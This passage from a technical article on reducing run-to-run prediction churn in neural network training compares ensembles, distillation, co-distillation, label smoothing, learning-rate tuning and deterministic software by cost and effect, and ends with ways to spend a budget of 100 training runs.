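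Fewer runs may be enough to show an average effect over many queries, because errors in the variance estimates partly cancel. Let $Q$ be the number of queries and $c$ the average squared correlation between the outputs for two different queries across runs. The number of runs needed is then multiplied by about

$$\frac{1+(Q-1)c}{Q}$$

With 1,000 queries and typical correlations of 0.3, $c$ and the factor are both 0.09. Detecting an average drop of 20% would then take about 58 runs per group instead of 630. The result would support a claim about those queries as a whole, but not about any one of them. A bootstrap that resamples whole runs accounts for these correlations automatically.

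For small networks, even the largest study in the table is practical. Jordan's fast CIFAR-10 recipe takes 3.29 seconds per run on one GPU, so 2,570 runs would take less than two and a half hours, not counting the time to compute the scores. A language model with 7 billion weights takes about 15,000 GPU-hours per run, so the smallest study would take 4.7 million GPU-hours.

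## Narrowing the spread without removing data

Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models halves the variance of every query without scoring any training examples. A study that tests whether removing data halves one query's variance needs about 314 training runs. Data removal should therefore be compared with simpler methods, which differ mainly in how much compute they add to training and to each prediction.

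### Averaging separately trained models

If the $K$ models in an ensemble are independent and each has run-to-run variance $\sigma^2$ on a query, their average output has variance $\sigma^2/K$. Averaging ten models therefore cuts the standard deviation by $1-1/\sqrt{10}$, or 68%, in line with the cut of nearly 70% in the chest X-ray study. For the invented cat photograph, the average probability of 0.735 is 1.2 standard deviations above the threshold for a single run and 3.9 for an ensemble of ten, so the ensemble is very unlikely to label the photograph "dog".

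Churn falls more slowly than variance. Two models tend to disagree on a query only if its average score gap is within about one standard deviation of zero. If the average gaps are spread evenly near zero, the share of queries in that range is proportional to the standard deviation, so churn should fall by a factor of $\sqrt K$. Summers and Dinneen measured slightly larger reductions with a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10.

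| Models averaged | Churn | Churn predicted by the $\sqrt K$ rule | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 7.6% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.11 |

The last row is the least precise, because 100 runs make only five separate ensembles of 20. The rule also holds up in other work. It predicts that averaging five models will reduce churn by 55%. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, averaged five models on each of six datasets, and churn fell by 51–59% on five of them and by 76% on the other.

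A team can estimate how much two ensembles would disagree from the way error falls as the ensemble grows. Let $f$ and $g$ be the outputs of two independent ensembles of $k$ models, and $y$ the right answer. Then

$$\Big(\frac{f+g}{2}-y\Big)^2=\frac{(f-y)^2+(g-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(f-g)^2}{4}$$

The average of $f$ and $g$ is itself an ensemble of $2k$ models. If $R_k$ is the mean squared error of a $k$-model ensemble, rearranging gives

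$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]=4\,(R_k-R_{2k})$$

If the error falls from 0.100 with five models to 0.098 with ten, two five-model ensembles typically differ by $\sqrt{0.008}$, or about 0.09. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses this midpoint argument for stacking, in which a linear regression sets how much weight each model gets. A regression on all $2k$ models does at least as well as the midpoint, so for stacking the right-hand side is an upper limit on the disagreement.

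An ensemble of $K$ models takes $K$ times the compute to train and to run, and it keeps any mistake that most runs make. But the extra compute can improve quality as well as repeatability. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, an ensemble of three language models with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the projected limit for a single model of any size trained on the same 200 million tokens.

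### Several predictions from one run

A snapshot ensemble avoids training several models. The learning rate falls to zero and jumps back up several times during one run, and the program saves the weights at each zero. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, averaging the predictions of five snapshots cut churn from 10.7% to 6.1%. Averaging five separately trained models cut it further, to 4.1%, because snapshots from one run share a training history. On handwritten digits, the snapshots only cut churn from 0.56% to 0.55%.

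Averaging one model's predictions over altered copies of the input also reduces churn. With flips and 81 crops of each image, churn fell to 6.9%. Adding the five snapshots lowered it to 4.6%, but the combination needs at least 405 forward passes per prediction. On ImageNet, flips and crops lowered churn only from 20.7% to 18.2%.

### Training models to agree

Distillation trains one more model, the student, to match an ensemble's average probabilities. Only the student makes predictions after that, so each prediction takes no more compute than usual. The ensemble's average varies less than a single model's predictions do, but the student's own starting weights and data order bring back some of the spread.

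Co-distillation skips the separate ensemble. It trains two models at once and penalizes them for disagreeing:

$$L(w_1)+L(w_2)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{1n}\,\|\,p_{2n})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{2n}\,\|\,p_{1n})\Big]$$

Here $p_{1n}$ and $p_{2n}$ are the two models' class probabilities for training example $n$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer keeps either model and discards the other.

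Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared both methods with a regularizer, an extra loss term that penalizes the entropy of predictions to make them more confident. This should reduce churn because predictions with wider margins are harder to reverse. Each figure is the churn between single models from ten independent repeats.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Entropy term | Distilled from two models | Co-distilled | Co-distilled with entropy term |
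|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% | 26.6% | 18.9% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet | 15.2% | 14.9% | 12.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| iNaturalist | 27.0% | 25.8% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| SVHN | 14.3% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| Training cost | 1× | 1× | 3× | 2× | 2× |

Co-distillation alone cut churn by 19–41%, roughly what the $\sqrt K$ rule predicts for averaging two models, but only one model has to run at prediction time. Better accuracy explains only part of the gain. On ImageNet, churn fell by 25% and the error rate by 3%, both in relative terms. Some of the extra agreement is on mistakes. When one CIFAR-10 model mislabelled an image, a model from another run gave a different label 54% of the time after ordinary training and 37% after co-distillation.

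The entropy term is hardly worth using alone. It cut churn by only 1–4%, and those figures are for the strength that gave the lowest churn, which makes the method look better than it is. It also raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.2 to 17.4 points, while co-distillation lowered it to 11.4. A second regularizer, which pushes predictions away from equal probabilities, slightly raised churn on two of the five datasets and increased the CIFAR-100 calibration error to 21.8 points.

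Co-distillation reduced churn less in Bahri and Jiang's experiments. On SVHN, with the same type of network, their best version lowered churn from 14.6% to 12.5%. They chose settings by accuracy first and churn second, whereas Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported the settings with the lowest churn. The two groups' training recipes also differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the reduction was smaller.

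For language models, the evidence on distillation concerns loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* distilled eight models into one with 300 million weights and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. Two models distilled this way could still give different answers, so a team that wants repeatability would have to measure the churn between them.

### When each run also resamples the data

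Prastalo and Jablonka's *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) seems to show that ensembles don't reduce churn. They trained small classifiers on nine chemistry datasets, using a new bootstrap of the training data for each retraining. Churn was between 8.0% and 21.8%, and averaging five models changed it by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine datasets.

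But all five models in each ensemble had trained on the same bootstrap, and averaging removes only randomness that differs between members. Bagging, which gives each member its own bootstrap, cut churn by 40–54% with five models. Prastalo and Jablonka's method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks on different bootstraps with a strong penalty for disagreeing, then averages them. It cut churn by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

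We can infer little from these results about retraining on a fixed dataset with new seeds, because a team that always trains on all its data has no variation from bootstrapping to average away. The bootstraps also came from one pool of molecules, so a large enough bagged ensemble would have almost no churn in this test, even if training on a newly collected pool would change its predictions.

The penalty also needs tuning for each kind of network. The strength chosen for the small classifiers lowered a pre-trained image network's accuracy by 26 points. A penalty 30 times weaker preserved the network's accuracy and still reduced churn.

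### Softening the labels

Label smoothing replaces a hard label with a slightly uncertain one. With $L$ classes and strength $a$, the correct class gets a target probability of $1-a+a/L$ and every other class gets $a/L$. For ten classes and $a=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

Bahri and Jiang adapt the smoothing to each example. They train a preliminary model, find the $k$ training examples with the most similar scores, and mix the average label of those neighbours into the target:

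$$y'=(1-a)\,y+a\Big(\frac{b}{L}\mathbf{1}+(1-b)\,\eta_k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the original label as a list of zeros with a single one, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, $\eta_k$ is the neighbours' average label, and $b$ sets the split between uniform and local smoothing. Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog", but 70% of its neighbours are labelled "cat". With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$, the target becomes 61% cat. The method therefore weakens suspicious labels that a developer might otherwise delete.

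The table gives churn over five runs per method. Mixup, one of the comparison methods, trains on blends of two examples and their labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Local smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.6% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| MNIST | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| CelebA faces, smiling | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
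| CelebA faces, high cheekbones | 10.2% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Phishing websites | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Local smoothing and mixup did best overall, but the comparison favours local smoothing because Bahri and Jiang tried 180 combinations of settings for it and four for mixup, then chose among them by test accuracy. In their SVHN results, accuracy was 71–74% with $a=0.005$, which leaves the labels almost unchanged, compared with 87% for ordinary training. Something other than the smoothing probably differed between those runs.

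They also tested anchoring, which mixes a preliminary model's predictions into the labels. Churn fell on four of the six datasets, but every run used the same preliminary model. The runs could therefore agree because their labels shared that model's random variation, and a team that repeated the whole procedure, training a new preliminary model each time, might see more churn. The same caution applies to local smoothing if all the runs share one preliminary model.

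### Learning rate and other settings

Some of the spread may come from poorly chosen settings, and better settings would remove that part without sacrificing accuracy. Jordan trained 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each of 13 learning rates, each double the last. A rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance, and doubling it caused the fivefold rise in population-level variance mentioned earlier. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't add much population-level variance. If so, tuning for accuracy would also remove this excess variance, but individual predictions would still change between runs, as they did in Jordan's main experiments, which used the rate of 0.5.

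Weight decay had a larger effect on churn than the entropy term did. In experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, adding a small amount of weight decay lowered churn from 8.4% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.2% to 26.8% on CIFAR-100. Error rates fell by nearly the same proportions, so most of the drop in churn probably came from the models being more accurate. Jordan's results without augmentation suggest that it also narrows the spread, and most image recipes already include it.

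Weight averaging replaces the final weights with their average over the later part of training, which could reduce variance across runs. In the earlier one-number model, with nine targets at 0 and one at 10, the final value has a variance of 0.47 across runs, but the average of the last $T$ values has a variance of about $9/T$, or 0.009 over 1,000 steps. In a neural network, though, averaging within one valley of the loss can't change which valley the run reached. Prastalo and Jablonka found no consistent reduction in churn from weight averaging, but their runs also used different bootstrap samples, which could have hidden a small effect.

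Starting every run from the same pre-trained model usually keeps the runs closer together because they share the same pre-training randomness. Averaging an ensemble of the fine-tuned models therefore can't remove the effect of that randomness. Fine-tuning runs can also still vary widely, as BERT-Large's did. For that kind of instability, Jordan cites advice from Mosbach and colleagues to warm up the learning rate, train for longer at a lower rate and use a correction to the Adam optimizer.

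### Deterministic software

Deterministic software makes a run exactly repeatable, but like fixing the seed, it doesn't narrow the spread of results across runs. Its computational overhead depends on the range of systems on which the run has to repeat.

Making a run repeatable on the same kind of machine adds fairly little time. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15% for cuDNN, a standard library of GPU operations. In language models, the main slowdown comes from computing the gradient of the attention layers, because GPU cores must add their results in a fixed order and some have to wait. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, report that this step processes up to 37.9% less data per second in deterministic mode. With that largest reduction, a run that normally spends a fifth of its time on this step would take about 12% longer. They rearranged the work so that cores wait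 less, which made the deterministic step up to 1.28 times faster. Making the other operations in a language model deterministic adds little time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large Chinese language model, reports deterministic operations throughout training "with minimal performance overhead".

Getting identical results on different hardware slows training much more. On one eight-GPU machine, Donaghy and colleagues' software was 12.2 times slower than optimized PyTorch with 16-bit numbers and 6.8 times slower with the 8-bit method they used for their model. The fivefold slowdown mentioned earlier is for six machines, where the gap is narrower partly because the PyTorch version lost more efficiency as machines were added. They also computed a digital fingerprint of the model at every step, which added about 6 seconds to a 22-second step. The system lets outsiders check any step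 on a consumer GPU.

### Spending 100 training runs

The table compares the methods by compute, as a multiple of one ordinary model's, and by how much they reduced churn on the datasets above. The networks and datasets differ between rows, so small differences don't establish a ranking.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Reduction in churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | 51–76% |
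| Snapshot ensemble of five | 1× | 5× | 2–43% |
| Distillation from two models | 3× | 1× | 6–31% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 1× | 19–41% (Bhojanapalli and colleagues); 5–36% (Bahri and Jiang) |
| Local label smoothing | About 2× | 1× | 24–54% |
| Label smoothing | 1× | 1× | 7–44% |
| Mixup | 1× | 1× | 16–35% |
| Entropy term | 1× | 1× | 1–4% |

Now suppose a team can afford 100 ordinary training runs on a fixed dataset. It could spend them in any of these ways:

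| Approach | Use of the 100 runs | What the team has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Ten ensembles of ten, to measure churn between them | Ten models per prediction, with a 68% smaller standard deviation |
| Distillation | Nine repeats of ten models plus a student (99 runs) | One student, with churn measured over nine |
| Co-distillation | 50 ordinary runs and 25 pairs | One model, with churn measured against ordinary training |
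| Label smoothing, mixup or a new learning rate | 50 runs with the change and 50 without | One model, probably with a modest gain |
| Data removal | 50 scoring runs, 25 without the chosen examples, 25 without random ones | One model, if the removal worked |
| Deterministic software | One recorded run, and other seeds for comparison | One exactly repeatable model, drawn from the usual distribution |

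For auditing, the team needs deterministic software, because averaging over runs cannot prove how a particular model was produced. If the auditors use different hardware and training takes five times as long, the budget covers only 20 runs. One recorded run is enough for the audit, and the team can use the others to check whether the audited model is typical.

A fair comparison of two training methods needs 50 ordinary runs of each, with every source of randomness varying. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's 64-epoch runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.03 points. If we compared one deterministic run of each method, the result would still depend on the seeds chosen. Comparing ensembles would test which method makes the better ensemble, but that method may not make the better single model.

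For stable decisions, the team should start with 50 ordinary runs, which measure the spread on every query and supply five ensembles of ten. If it can run ten forward passes per prediction, it can deploy one of those ensembles and save the other 50 runs. If it can run only one, co-distillation is the better-supported use of the remaining runs. Data removal is a weaker choice because, with 25 runs in each removal group, one query's variance would have to fall by about 56% for the drop to be two standard errors from zero.

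A team that can run two models on each input could also use the second to find cases for human review. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by how much two retrained models disagreed about them. The 30% with the most disagreement contained 48–83% of all the label changes across ten retrainings.
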